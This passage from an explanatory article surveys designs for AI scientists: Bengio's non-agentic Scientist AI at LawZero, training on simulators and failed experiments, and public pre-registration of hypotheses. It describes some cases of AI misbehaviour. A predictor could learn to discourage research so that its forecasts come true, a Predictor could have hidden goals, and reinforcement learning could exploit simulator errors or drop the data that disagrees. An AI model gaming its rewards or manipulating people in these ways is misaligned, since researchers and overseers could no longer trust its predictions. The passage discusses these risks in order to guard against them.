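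How well this works depends on whether the system recognises claims that share a source. Suppose an author is twice as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten authors reached the claim independently, they provide evidence of about 1,000 to 1 (2¹⁰) in its favour. If nine of them copied the tenth, the evidence is only 2 to 1. A scientific consensus usually lies between these extremes, and working out where requires knowing how the field developed.

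Bengio and colleagues also forbid training that rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If it forecasts that a line of research will fail, laboratories may drop the research, which makes the forecast come true. A system rewarded for that outcome could learn to discourage research instead of predicting its results. Under their rule, each training run uses a fixed set of data, and later observations can enter only a future run, as ordinary evidence.

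They use this rule to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They sort possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups before training. If training can increase that share by at most a factor of C, then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality follows easily from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measured values. The result covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not ordinary errors, misuse by people, or agents that use the Predictor as a component.

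### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

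The published results so far are mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal safety argument that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. Bengio and colleagues list what the software for separating claims from facts must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. In an experiment described on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing language models (8 to 32 billion parameters) at one sentence of a text, and the models could often identify the sentence. That result may matter for safety, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI can do science.

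The 2025 paper proposes first training an existing language model further to generate explanations, which would be enough for a guardrail. Its long-term plan is to train a replacement from scratch, so that the new model never learns to imitate or please people.

Even a complete Scientist AI would not be an automated scientist, because the Predictor only estimates probabilities. LawZero would leave searching and using tools to separate software that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking for harm. That software would have to direct the research, and the agents that do this today were trained partly with rewards for completing tasks. Simple software that always runs the experiment expected to yield the most information might be enough. But if developers trained the software on the outcomes of whole projects, this would bring back the goal-seeking that the design is meant to avoid,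 and the safety argument would no longer apply. LawZero lists agentic extensions among its current research directions.

### Training on simulators

Bisht and colleagues also propose keeping the language model and having it learn from simulated experiments. Scientists already have detailed simulators, such as programs that calculate how the atoms in a material move. A model could propose an experiment, get the simulated result within minutes or hours, and repeat this many times. It would learn from its failures as well as its successes, with the simulator acting as a verifier.

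Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which training on data from physics simulators improved language models' performance on International Physics Olympiad problems. The models had not trained on those problems, so something they learned from the simulations carried over. The result shows that simulators can teach a model to use a theory. It doesn't show whether they can also teach a model to question one, because Olympiad problems have known answers within established physics.

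A simulator also contains only what its programmers put in. Adam was wrong about the gene BCY1 because its model of metabolism left out regulation, and a language model trained on that model would have had the same gap. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since it rewards any proposal that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the simulator. Developers would need to compare the simulator with real experiments regularly and correct it when the results differ. Bisht and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might instead drop the materials on which they disagree, which are the ones that show what the simulator is missing.

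### Training on failures

A model can also learn from real experiments that failed, but how much the failures help depends on how many successes it has. In a study by Toniato and colleagues that used artificially generated failures, reinforcement learning with failures did better than ordinary training on the successes when there were 34 failures for each success, but worse when there were 3.4. The first two rounds of the October chemistry project produced 38 successes and 442 failures, or about 12 failures for each success. That falls between the two ratios, so the study doesn't show which kind of training would have made better use of those results.

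Training examples need to be varied as well as numerous. In one of the data sets examined by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, almost 45,000 of 75,600 reactions used the same reagent. When the researchers skewed another training set to a similar degree, prediction errors rose by about 30 per cent. Errors fell substantially with only a few thousand varied examples. The October failures varied little because nearly all the first-round experiments contained the same two clashing ingredients. A model trained on them might learn little more than to avoid that pair.

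A model would have to learn tacit knowledge from other sources. Bisht and colleagues suggest filming laboratory work and having experienced researchers annotate the videos, which would be expensive and hard to standardise. They also suggest training models on public peer reviews to teach them which questions are worth asking. Reviews of research proposals would be especially useful, because the reviewers judged the ideas before anyone knew the results. But reviewers can share a field's prejudices, and a model trained on their reviews could learn them.

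### Registering hypotheses in advance

Failed experiments can't help other groups unless someone publishes them. Bisht and colleagues therefore want every AI scientist to record its hypotheses in a public database before it runs a simulation or a laboratory test. Clinical researchers already have to register their trials in advance. An AI system's software could record its hypotheses automatically.

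The database's main purpose is to expose selective reporting. If an agent tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. A reader who sees only those 50 cannot know about the other 950, but the database would list them all. Because registration would be automatic, it also wouldn't depend on the agent to keep good records, which the agents in the study of 15 open problems often failed to do.

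Developers could also train models on the database, since it would show which ideas had failed. They could reward a model for proposing hypotheses that differ from those already registered. That reward would need a check on quality, because a model could earn it most easily by proposing silly hypotheses.

Registration leaves the language model unchanged, so it could work with any of the other designs. Bisht and colleagues present it as a proposal and acknowledge that it would be hard to get everyone to take part. Companies have good reason not to, since a drug company that registered its hypotheses would be telling its competitors what it was working on. Keeping the entries secret for a few years would ease that worry and still prevent the company from changing its predictions afterwards, but other researchers would have to wait to learn which hypotheses had failed. A company could also run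 its tests privately first and register only the hypotheses that had passed, which would give the database the same bias towards success as the published literature.
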